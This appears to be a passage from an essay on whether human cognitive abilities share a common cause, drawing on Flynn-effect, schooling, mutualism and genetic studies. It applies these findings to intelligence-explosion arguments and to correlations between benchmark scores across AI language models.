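For most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher on intelligence tests than the one before. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combines 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people. From 1909 to 2013, overall scores rose by about 0.28 IQ points a year. At that rate, an average person from 1909 would score about 71 on the norms of 2013.

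Scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose by 0.41 points a year, spatial scores by 0.30 and scores for learned knowledge by 0.21, so the abilities showed both joint growth and divergence.

A rise in g would also produce uneven gains, with the largest on the tests that have the highest g loadings. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) pooled 11 comparisons covering 16,663 people and found a correlation of −.38 between a test's loading and its gain. The correlation should have been close to 1 if g alone had risen, or if all of Thomson's bonds had strengthened evenly.

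*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examined the gains test by test, using the scores of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky. The twins took the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999, at up to five ages between 7 and 15. General ability rose by about 3.1 IQ points per decade of birth. Coding, in which children copy symbols according to a key, rose by 5.2 points, while vocabulary showed no significant rise.

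They then compared each test's gain with the gain its loading predicted. Only these differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Test | Gain compared with prediction, in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Coding | +3.25 |
| Picture arrangement | +3.2 |
| Picture completion | +1.15 |
| Similarities | −1.1 |
| Information | −1.9 |
| Vocabulary | −3.25 |

For coding and vocabulary, the error in the prediction is as large as the whole rise in general ability. The figures are approximate because the single-factor model fitted the data rather badly. But vocabulary had the highest g loading of the four tests in the Scottish table and its scores hardly changed, which is a problem for any account that attributes most of the gains to g.

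Some researchers call gains that don't follow g "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that the damage from iodine deficiency or a head injury doesn't follow g exactly either, and nobody calls that damage unreal. This seems right, and it matters for scaling because a mind can become much more capable in ways that its general factor doesn't predict.

Some abilities have declined. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025. Depending on the ability, the yearly change ranged from −0.11 to +0.30 IQ points. Over fifty years, those two rates would produce a gap of about 20 points. According to the analysis, many tests also changed over time, which makes it hard to separate real changes in ability from changes in the questions. Overall gains have slowed or stopped in several countries, and *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn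 Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* mentions a reversal in Denmark.

The correlations between abilities have changed much less than the scores. In the Austrian data from 2005 to 2018, scores rose by about 3 to 14 IQ points. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that a measure of how well a single factor accounted for the scores fell only from .908 to .892, which was not statistically significant. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found gains on most tests among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, and no meaningful change in the positive manifold.

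Mutualism can accommodate these uneven gains, but it didn't predict them. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest adding the environment to their model. People with higher ability tend to find or create more demanding surroundings, which raise their ability further, so a small improvement in living conditions could lead to a large gain in ability. Different links between the environment and each ability might then explain why the gains were uneven, but a model with that much freedom could explain almost any pattern.

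Studies of the Flynn effect also compare different people. Those born later grew up with different food, schools, families and jobs, and probably had more practice at taking tests. The effect shows that a population's abilities can rise at different rates, but it doesn't show what improving one ability does to the others in the same mind.

### Extra years at school

The effects of schooling are easier to interpret because governments sometimes change how much schooling children get. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, earlier in some areas than in others. A study of more than 100,000 men estimated that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points, as Ritchie, Bates and Deary recount in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015).

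Ritchie and colleagues tested whether schooling raises g or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 Scots born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about 70, the participants took ten tests, including the one from their childhood. After adjusting for the scores at 11, the researchers compared three models of how schooling might have affected the later scores. The table gives each model's AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra complexity and for which lower values are better.

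| Route from schooling to test scores | AIC |
|---|---|
| Through g only | 53,515 |
| Through g, and directly to two tests | 53,506 |
| Directly to seven tests, and not through g | 53,496 |

The model in which schooling had no effect on g fitted best. The largest direct effect was on remembering a story, where an extra year of school was associated with a gain of about 2 IQ points. Schooling had no detectable direct effect on three tests of working memory: repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and repeating a sequence of positions. So if working memory is part of a bottleneck that limits most abilities, ordinary schooling doesn't seem to widen it.

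This result is consistent with Spearman's view. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as concluding in 1927 that education mainly affects the specific parts of abilities and normally has little if any influence on g. There may be a common cause that schooling can't raise, but in that case the gain of 3.7 points a year in Norway is no evidence that anyone can raise it.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that if g is only a consequence of how abilities affect one another, education could act only on narrow abilities, so we shouldn't expect a direct effect on g. Those abilities might still improve one another afterwards. The Scottish data can't show whether they did, because a gain on a test could come from what the school taught or from improvement in another ability.

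The data are also a weak test of sampling. Scores for remembering a story correlate .40 with scores for reordering letters and numbers. If schooling had strengthened all the bonds behind story memory evenly, the simple sampling model would predict an effect of about .06 on the reordering test. That is no larger than the smallest direct effect the researchers reported, so they could easily have missed it.

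The gap of nearly sixty years is another weakness. School might have raised g in young adults, with the benefit fading before they were 70. The participants' years of schooling were also not randomly assigned, and adjusting for one test at age 11 can't remove every earlier difference between them.

Training a single ability would be a more direct test. Ritchie and colleagues cite reviews of working-memory training, which found that people improved at working memory and closely related tasks but not at reasoning or arithmetic, although other research conflicts with this. Working memory and reasoning correlate strongly across people, so the simple sampling model predicts that the training would substantially improve reasoning. The lack of improvement fits a common-cause model in which training changes only the specific part of working memory. It also fits mutualism if abilities have stopped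 helping one another grow by adulthood.

### Does one ability help another to grow?

Mutualism predicts that among children who are equally good at reasoning, those with larger vocabularies will improve more at reasoning. The simplest versions of the common-cause and sampling explanations don't predict this. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later on average.

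Their model of growth in reasoning was

*change in reasoning* = *β* × *earlier reasoning* + *γ* × *earlier vocabulary*

with a matching equation for vocabulary. The number *β* is usually negative, because people who are already good at something tend to improve less. The number *γ*, called the coupling, shows whether the other ability predicts growth.

They compared three accounts:

- *g theory*: changes in one general ability drive both scores, with no coupling.
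- *Investment theory*: people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning predicts growth in vocabulary but not the reverse.
- *Mutualism*: each ability predicts growth in the other.

The mutualism model fitted the data best by a wide margin. The standardised coupling was .20 from vocabulary to growth in reasoning and .14 from reasoning to growth in vocabulary. On their own, these correspond to about 4 percent of the differences in how much people improved in reasoning and about 2 percent in vocabulary.

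Coupling can also appear when neither ability helps the other. Suppose two people both score 29 on the reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. If a single g lies behind both tests, the person with the larger vocabulary probably has a higher g and was unlucky on the reasoning test. Their reasoning score should rise next time, even if vocabulary contributes nothing. The study's g model should allow for this, and it fitted worse, but it estimated g from only two tests. Kievit and colleagues call it relatively simplistic for this reason.

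One ability may also raise another through other people. A teacher who notices a teenager's large vocabulary may put them in a harder class, where they learn to reason better. This effect depends on schools as well as on the mind.

The result has held up in other age groups. Kievit and colleagues had predicted stronger coupling in younger children, and their 2019 study of six- to eight-year-olds found it. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* tested children with and without language disorder three times between ages 7 and 13, using block design instead of abstract patterns to measure reasoning. The couplings were all positive, from .13 to .28. *Cognitive and Academic Skills in Two Developmental Cohorts of Different Ability Level* lists reports of similar two-way effects between working memory and both reading and mathematics.

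Abilities don't always help each other grow. *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills* (Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2022) studied British infants from an autism study. Their language and fine motor skills improved together, but being good at one didn't predict faster growth in the other. Something that affects both, such as general maturation, would explain this better than mutual help. Kievit and colleagues also cite a study in which vocabulary predicted gains in reading comprehension but not the reverse, and another in which IQ and reading were coupled in typical readers but not in persistently poor ones.

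So many pairs of abilities probably don't affect each other, or do so in only one direction. This weakens the prediction that adding new abilities to a mind will improve all the old ones.

### Direct contests between the models

In the mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated, so the general factor should become stronger as children develop. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this prediction in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The general factor became slightly stronger up to about age ten, but much, perhaps all, of that increase came from differences in the number of tests each age group took.

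A supporter of mutualism can reply that the general factor forms before the age of two and a half. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months whose test scores correlated much less than those of older children. Their simulation with an early, stable general factor would also fit this reply, but its adult correlations are far too high. With weaker interactions, the correlations are more realistic, but the general factor keeps growing stronger through most of development, which Gignac didn't find. A more complicated set of interactions might produce both realistic correlations and a general factor that stabilizes early, but the simple model can't.

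In another test, published in 2016, Gignac examined what remains of the narrower abilities after removing g. According to Kievit and colleagues, the pattern was more compatible with g theory than with mutualism.

Other researchers have compared how well factor models and network models fit the same scores. A network model has no general factor and directly links two tests if they still correlate after allowing for all the other tests. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, argue that standard software isn't suitable for this comparison. They used a newer program to reanalyse scores from the Wechsler adult test. The results favoured a network, and similar networks appeared in separate samples.

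*The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* points out that researchers in earlier comparisons had removed weak links from the network before measuring its fit. A model that only has to reproduce the remaining links may look better than one that has to reproduce every correlation. A good fit can also have several causes. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) list three reasons why one kind of factor model might fit better than another: it may be closer to the truth, the measures of fit may favour it, or a network may have produced the data.

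*Comparing factor and network models of cognitive abilities using twin data* (2024) extends the comparison to identical and non-identical twins, which helps to separate genetic from environmental influences. High heritability alone doesn't favour a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues show that g can be highly heritable in their model even if entirely unrelated genes affect each ability's resource limit. The model also explains why heritability rises during childhood, because resource limits matter more as abilities approach their final levels.

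The mutualism model doesn't easily explain why tests with higher loadings on the general factor tend to be more heritable. Mutual help alone doesn't produce this pattern, so van der Maas and colleagues had to add small genetic correlations between the resource limits, which they admit undermines the idea of the model.

The other difficulty is how far the same genes affect different abilities. If genes and environments influence each resource limit independently, both influences spread through the same links, so the genetic influences on two abilities should correlate only about as strongly as the abilities do, or .51 in the simulated population. The simple bonds model predicts a similar correlation. Defenders of g cite genetic studies in which the correlation is close to 1. If they are right, abilities share something from the start, though it could be many genes that each affect many parts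 of the brain.

### The same people on a hundred days

All these studies compare people with one another, even when they follow people over time. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) instead examined how each person's performance varied from day to day, in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. In about 100 daily sessions over roughly six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks. The tasks measured comparison speed, memory for recent information and working memory, each with words, numbers, and shapes or positions.

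This let the researchers ask whether a person who does unusually well on one task on a given day also does well on the others that day. They calculated an index, with a maximum of 3, of how evenly the nine tasks followed a general factor.

| Comparison | Index |
|---|---|
| Between people | 2.93 |
| Within one person, over all days | 2.08 |
| Within one person, after removing gradual trends | 1.06 |

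The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, especially after the researchers removed the effects of practice and other slow changes. People also differed from one another. For almost all the tasks, the correlations between people predicted somebody's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's average every time.

These results count against a common cause that affects every ability and changes from day to day, as a supply of mental energy might, but not against one that stays fixed, such as the size of an adult's brain. They also fit poorly with the simplest sampling model. If bonds varied independently from day to day, as they do from person to person, tests that share bonds should correlate within people too. Mutualism doesn't have this problem, because in that model abilities strengthen each other over years of development. Daily scores are noisy, however,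 which may explain some of the weakness of the correlations within people.

The study also found that practice changed what the working-memory tasks measured. Before the hundred days of practice, scores on these tasks correlated between .82 and .96 with reasoning on a separate paper test, after correction for measurement error. Afterwards, the correlations were between .50 and .68, and the drop was statistically significant at two of the three presentation speeds. Participants had become better at the tasks, but their scores were less informative about their reasoning. The same could be true of any trained mind judged by a test it has practised.

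### How much the human evidence can tell us

No simple version of the three explanations fits all of this evidence. The uneven gains across generations and from schooling suggest that people have mostly improved particular abilities rather than a single g behind them. The coupling studies support the idea that abilities help each other develop to some extent in childhood and adolescence. The genetic correlations suggest that abilities also share causes from the beginning. Kievit and colleagues think that a general factor and this mutual help probably operate together, with early differences between children growing as their abilities develop. A mixture of this kind seems most likely.

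Researchers have measured only small mutual benefits between abilities. Based on the figures in the 2017 study, a person one standard deviation better at vocabulary gained roughly 0.4 points more on the reasoning test over a year and a half, which is about an eighth of that test's standard deviation of 3.2 points.

The help one ability gives another can accumulate, but growth in reasoning also slowed as people got better at it. If both rates continued, a permanent advantage of one standard deviation in vocabulary would eventually raise reasoning by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effect of reasoning on vocabulary is about the same size. In the 2006 model, two abilities grow without limit only if the product of these two effects is at least 1. Here it is about 0.15. The true figure could be higher, because some of the apparent slowing is measurement error, and a mind has many more than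 two abilities. Still, these data don't suggest that vocabulary and reasoning are close to causing runaway growth in each other.

Better measurements of ordinary people wouldn't settle what happens at abilities far above theirs. Suppose each standard deviation of vocabulary adds an eighth of a standard deviation to reasoning, however large the vocabulary. Or suppose the benefit starts at that rate but levels off, never exceeding half a standard deviation. For somebody two standard deviations above average in vocabulary, the two forecasts differ by about 0.02 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the reasoning test. A study of 566 people could not detect that difference. For a mind 100 standard deviations above average in vocabulary, the straight line predicts a gain in reasoning of about 12.5 standard deviations, while the curve that levels off predicts about half of one.

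## 2010 to 2026: arguments from human correlations to superhuman minds

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could therefore design a still better machine, which could in turn design a better one. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this idea into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

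If each generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that defences of the hypothesis like the constant-gain argument rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

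### Capacities that rise with design ability

Chalmers expected some critics to deny that intelligence is a single thing, so he restated the argument without that assumption. The new version uses a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a capacity H that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning. G has to "loosely track" H, meaning that a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H.

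This condition allows wide divergence. If H rises by one point whenever G grows tenfold, H will eventually pass any level, although making G a million times greater adds only six points. The condition does rule out a ceiling. In the bottleneck example, verbal ability stayed at 50 however far attention improved, so attention didn't loosely track verbal ability, even though the two could correlate well among ordinary people. For abilities within one mind, the argument needs either a common cause with no upper limit or mutual help that never levels off, and a correlation among humans is not enough to establish either.

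Chalmers calls the extent to which capacities correlate "a substantive open question", and he warns that a measure that correlates with certain capacities in humans may not do so in artificial systems. But he suspects that enough capacities would rise together to make an intelligence explosion interesting. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or machines might choose not to build the next generation.

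He also replies to doubts about the correlations. He says they need to hold only in some type of system that we can build, not in every possible mind. He adds that G needn't raise H in the same mind, as long as it raises the ability to create systems that have H.

The second reply is the best part of the argument because it doesn't need any of the three explanations of the positive manifold. A programmer who speaks no Hungarian can write a program that translates it. In the terms used for scaling, the programmer is adding new parts, and the new ability comes from good design rather than from a link between old abilities. But the designer still needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, which is easy for a chess program and much harder for a program that judges character.

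Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries in a paper also called *The Singularity*. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Ten thousand gene variants

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argued that humans could go far beyond the present range of cognitive ability. He estimated that roughly 10,000 gene variants, each with a small effect, account for normal differences in this ability. The estimate is rough because it came from a few thousand people and the noise was somewhat larger than the signal.

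If the effects add up, one standard deviation of ability corresponds to about 100 (√10,000) extra favourable variants. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu's popular version of the argument in *Nautilus*, converts this to more than 1,000 IQ points.

Like a mind made of Thomson's bonds, a person with only the favourable variants could be far outside the human range, even though each of those variants already exists in some human.

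The figure of 100 is too high by Hsu's own numbers because it ignores how rare the variants are, a simplification he mentions. In his more detailed example, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants, and someone 3 standard deviations above average carries 900. Removing all 1,000 would therefore add about 30 standard deviations, giving an IQ of about 550, which is still far beyond any human who has ever lived.

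Breeders have produced changes of this size in other species. Hsu cites a maize experiment that has run for more than 100 generations, in which the strains selected for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, while wild chickens lay about one a month.

Whether the effects would keep adding up is less clear. Hsu cites evidence that relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and that additive models predict the traits of dairy cattle well. But he explains that even strongly interacting genes can produce nearly additive differences between individuals. In his example, people within 3 standard deviations of the average differ from it by at most 100 unfavourable variants, while the forecast assumes that the effects still add up at a difference of 1,000.

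Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the plan to turn every gene up to its maximum and complains that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. Hsu largely concedes the second point, saying it isn't clear that IQ scores have any meaning in that range.

A more serious problem is how broad the improvement would be. The Nautilus article describes a person with nearly perfect recall, very fast calculation, geometric imagination in higher dimensions and several trains of thought at once. It appeals to the positive manifold, but its calculation concerns only the general factor, g. For all the other abilities to rise as far, the variants that raise g would have to raise each of them about equally, so the argument needs a common cause at the level of the genes.

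### What selecting for one ability does to another

Animal breeders have a standard formula for this problem. Suppose they choose parents that are *S* standard deviations above average on ability A. The expected gains in the next generation are

*gain in A* = *S* × *h*²_A

*gain in B* = *S* × *h*_A × *h*_B × *r*

Here *h*² is heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from the additive effects of their genes, and *h* is its square root. The genetic correlation *r* measures how far the same genetic differences affect both abilities. The table shows the gains, in standard deviations, when the parents are 2 standard deviations above average on A and both abilities have a heritability of .5.

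| Genetic correlation | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

If B's heritability were only .2, its gain at a genetic correlation of .6 would fall to about 0.4. If the genetic correlations between mental abilities are close to 1, as defenders of g report, and heritabilities are similar, selecting for one ability would raise the others almost as much. At lower correlations, the gap between A and B widens with every generation.

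Even without any breeding, people who are extreme in one ability are usually less extreme in a correlated one. Suppose abilities A and B correlate .41 in a population of a million. The person who is best at A will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on it, but we should expect them to be only about 2 above average on B. At that level, more than 20,000 people would be better at B. The chance that the same person is best at both is roughly one in a thousand.

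The genetic correlation can also change as selection continues. Suppose 100 variants have equal effects on abilities A and B, and half the population has each variant. Eighty raise both abilities and the other 20 raise A but lower B, so the genetic correlation is .6. If breeders or gene editors kept selecting until they could make no further progress toward their goal, the final levels of A and B would depend on that goal, ignoring the environment.

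| Goal | Final gain in A | Final gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| A as high as possible | 10 | 6 |
| B as high as possible | 6 | 10 |
| A and B equally | 8 | 8 |

All three minds are far outside the human range on both abilities, but no mind can have the maximum of both. In the last case, everyone has the 80 shared variants, so individuals differ only in the 20 variants that help A and harm B, and the genetic correlation falls from .6 to −1. From then on, raising A from 8 to 10 would lower B from 8 to 6.

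A correlation can also merely weaken. If the variants that help both A and B have the largest effects, selection for A uses them up first and leaves the variants that help only A.

Hsu's own examples involve such trade-offs. Oil content is a share of the maize kernel, so when it rises, the share of something else must fall. Hens that lay an egg a day are prone to brittle bones because eggshells take so much of their calcium. These examples show that the size of the response in one trait doesn't predict what happens to the rest of the animal, though they don't show that memory would suffer if somebody maximised mathematical ability.

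### Many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of a scale of intelligence is a mistake. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an April 2017 essay in The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less capable in other respects. Kelly regards the human mind as another specialised bundle of abilities, in a corner of the space of possible minds. He expects machines to surpass us in many dimensions, but no single machine to surpass us in all of them.

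A commentary in The New Atlantis supports Kelly's view, adding that dogs read human behaviour in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows are much better than dogs at using tools. According to its postscript, people who are good at some mental tasks do tend to be good at others, but this doesn't conflict with that view. That seems right, because we can't use a correlation among people to rank a dog against a crow.

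Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be better than another in all of them. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, makes this point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every major league centre fielder is far better than its author at each of these. One reader responds that we may not know the component skills of intelligence as we do those of a centre fielder.

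How likely a machine is to beat the best humans at everything depends partly on how many abilities are counted and how closely they are linked. Suppose a machine has a 95 percent chance of beating the best human at any given ability. Its chance of winning at all of fifty abilities is only 8 percent if the chances are independent, but 95 percent if the abilities rise and fall together perfectly.

Kelly also argues that no mind can be the best at everything because "You can only have tradeoffs." This holds only if abilities compete for something limited, as in the version of mutualism with negative interactions. Engineers do face such tradeoffs, but within a given technology and budget. A new phone takes better pictures than a digital camera from 2000 did, though a new specialised camera takes better ones still. Kelly's rule implies that a general AI will lose to specialised AIs of its own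 generation, but not that it will lose to humans, whose brains are also all-purpose compromises and run on about 20 watts.

Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit. Kelly himself calls a pocket calculator a genius at mathematics, so humans are clearly below the maximum in arithmetic, at least.

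*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the argument more carefully. Combining a mind's abilities into one score requires choosing tasks and weighting them, and equally reasonable choices could give a very different score. The paper adds that success on IQ-style puzzles correlates with a wider capacity, at best, "in one species". An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no human would do, but humans fall for optical illusions. On this view, neither error is much evidence of what else the mind can do. The paper predicts that humans will keep some advantages over machines as long as their architectures differ.

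The objection about weights doesn't apply if one mind is better at everything, because every choice of weights then ranks it higher. The paper also relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. Its argument about machines is stronger. A different architecture is a good reason to expect an unfamiliar profile of abilities, just as aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than birds but still can't land on a twig. It is a weaker reason to expect permanent gaps.

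### Should engineers copy g?

In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) distinguish two kinds of project. Some researchers want a machine that behaves as intelligently as a human, by whatever means. For them, the general factor (g) may be a useful measure, and IQ tests could be one check among several. Others want to copy the mechanisms that make humans intelligent. For g to help them, it would have to be a real mechanism in the brain, which Serpico and Frixione doubt. They prefer explanations like mutualism, and warn that building one general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy.

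The warning is reasonable for someone who wants to copy the brain, but engineers can build a common cause into a machine whether or not the brain has one. If every program on a computer runs on the same processor, a faster processor speeds them all up. Whether the brain has a single common cause is therefore poor evidence about whether a machine's abilities would grow together.

Using IQ tests as a measure is also less safe than it sounds, because researchers worked out what the scores predict by studying people.

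### Abilities in the wrong order

Some critics go further and say that an AI has no IQ. They point out that machines acquired abilities in an order no child would follow. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before computers could write a decent essay. Later, language models wrote fluent essays while still failing to count the letters in a word. The critics argue that if AI had something like a general factor, developers could have used a few tests to predict which abilities were coming next. Instead, developers were often surprised by what each larger model could do.

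The usual reply is that a general factor requires only that systems which are better at one task tend to be better at others, not that their abilities follow a human order. Cars overtook horses on roads long before any car could match a horse on rough ground, yet a car with a better engine may do better on both. If developers try to improve one thing and find that a dozen others have improved too, that is, if anything, some evidence of a correlation.

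Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by IQ. The critics mean a number that predicts which tasks a new system will be able to do, and a positive correlation between abilities isn't enough to provide that. Their opponents mean the correlation, which researchers can measure across AI models as they do across people.

Some people hope that a dangerous AI will become able to do one harmful thing, such as breaking into computers, before it can do others, and that this will serve as a warning. The more closely its abilities are linked, the more likely they are to arrive together, and the less warning there will be.

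### One brain design

A correlation describes a population, and it can reverse when the population changes. Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary correlate .48 among a thousand people, as they did in the Scottish sample. If ten calculators join the group, each 100 standard deviations above the human average in arithmetic and 5 below it in vocabulary, the correlation across the whole group becomes −.40, although it is still .48 among the people.

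People resemble one another far more than they resemble calculators. Hsu describes biology, to a first approximation, as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". He thinks that most individual differences come from how the gadgets combine rather than from the gadgets themselves. If so, the positive manifold reflects what happens when the combinations vary and the gadgets stay mostly the same, and it is more relevant to Hsu's edited humans, who would still have human brains, than to a machine.

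Correlations between test scores also leave out what all people have in common. Nearly everyone can remember a conversation after hearing it once, and nearly every ability depends on this kind of memory. But something that doesn't vary can't produce a correlation, so a table of test scores doesn't show how much we rely on it. A machine without this memory could excel at every test in the table and still be unable to do a job that required remembering what happened last week.

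How far these correlations carry over to a machine depends on why human abilities correlate. A good blood supply may help every part of a human brain, but that cause doesn't apply to a computer. Mutual help between abilities could carry over if the machine uses one skill to learn another. The correlations most likely to carry over come from overlaps between the tasks themselves, since any mind that learns physics from a textbook has to be able to read. Solving an equation and hearing which of two notes is higher have no obvious overlap of this kind. Those abilities correlated .45 among Spearman's schoolboys, probably because of something about the boys, so this gives little reason to expect a machine that is brilliant at algebra to be good at telling pitches apart.

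## 2023 to 2026: correlated abilities across AI models

Van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson (2021), in *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?*, proposed studying chess engines the way psychologists study people, because engines, unlike people, can be built by the thousand with known designs. Their example was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns mostly by playing against itself. Its developers have produced hundreds of thousands of versions, which differ in network size, hardware and training. A single rating shows which version is strongest, but one may be unusually good at endgames and another at very fast games. The researchers proposed testing these skills separately and running a factor analysis on the scores.

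They thought a general factor would probably appear, and asked what it would mean. It might represent one source of chess strength, such as computing speed, or only summarise the program's many parts. Researchers have long disputed the same question about people, but the program's developers know how they made each version.

### The positive manifold in language models

Researchers have since measured correlations between abilities in language models, though the models in the first studies are long out of date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two of these studies. One, from 2023, found an average correlation of .56 between tasks, and explaining the results took three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of .73.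 According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance.

More recent studies have found much the same. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 tests, including four that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request. The study counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries, and 96 entries had scores on all 12 tests. The first principal component accounted for 79 percent of the variance.

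The share depends on the number of tests, so the table also gives the share people would show on the same number of tests if every pair correlated at .41, the human average that Erceg and colleagues found.

| Models or entries | Tests | General factor's share, AI models | Expected share, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 591 | 12 | 66% | 46% |
| 156 | 10 | 75% | 47% |
| 96 | 12 | 79% | 46% |
| 19 (Krakauer's five-test analysis) | 5 | 90% | 53% |

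The studies didn't all calculate the share in the same way, but the models are clearly well above people in every row.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how AI models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation was .79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

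The general factor looks weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component accounts for only about half the variance. That analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores from similar models. The first component's share depends on which tests and models are included.

The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for counting them. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. Zhu's own study and the one by Haznitrama and colleagues each found one factor using a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than random numbers would produce in a table of the same size.

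Even creative abilities are correlated across models. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scored 83 models in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas, and one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance. Each area score averaged several sets of tasks, which removes much of the noise and raises the correlations. But on five tasks that people also did, creativity was more general in the models than in the people.

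### The rise and fall of the general factor

To find out whether the general factor had changed over time, Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The table was 42 percent full, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 correlations were positive, and they averaged .82.

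Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Its weights ranged only from .44 to .46, so the general factor was nearly the unweighted average of the five scores.

Equal weights matter for scaling because unequal loadings make abilities diverge in Spearman's model. Here the loadings range only from about .93 to .98. If g were a cause, raising it by 10 standard deviations would open a gap of about half a standard deviation between the tests with the highest and lowest loadings. For human tests with loadings of .8 and .5, the gap was 3 standard deviations.

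Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer also adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. The correlations were still all positive, averaging .71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. A model that was good at arithmetic for its date was usually good at science for its date too.

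He then divided the models into four periods and left out the science test, which few early models had taken.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI labs first took the same approach, using larger networks and more data, and later took different ones, building models that specialised in code, reasoned step by step or used tools. This is plausible, but the last figure can't support it. If four models took four tests with unrelated scores, the first component would still account for about 60 percent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models always correlate somewhat by chance. Krakauer also treats the result for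 this period as only descriptive.

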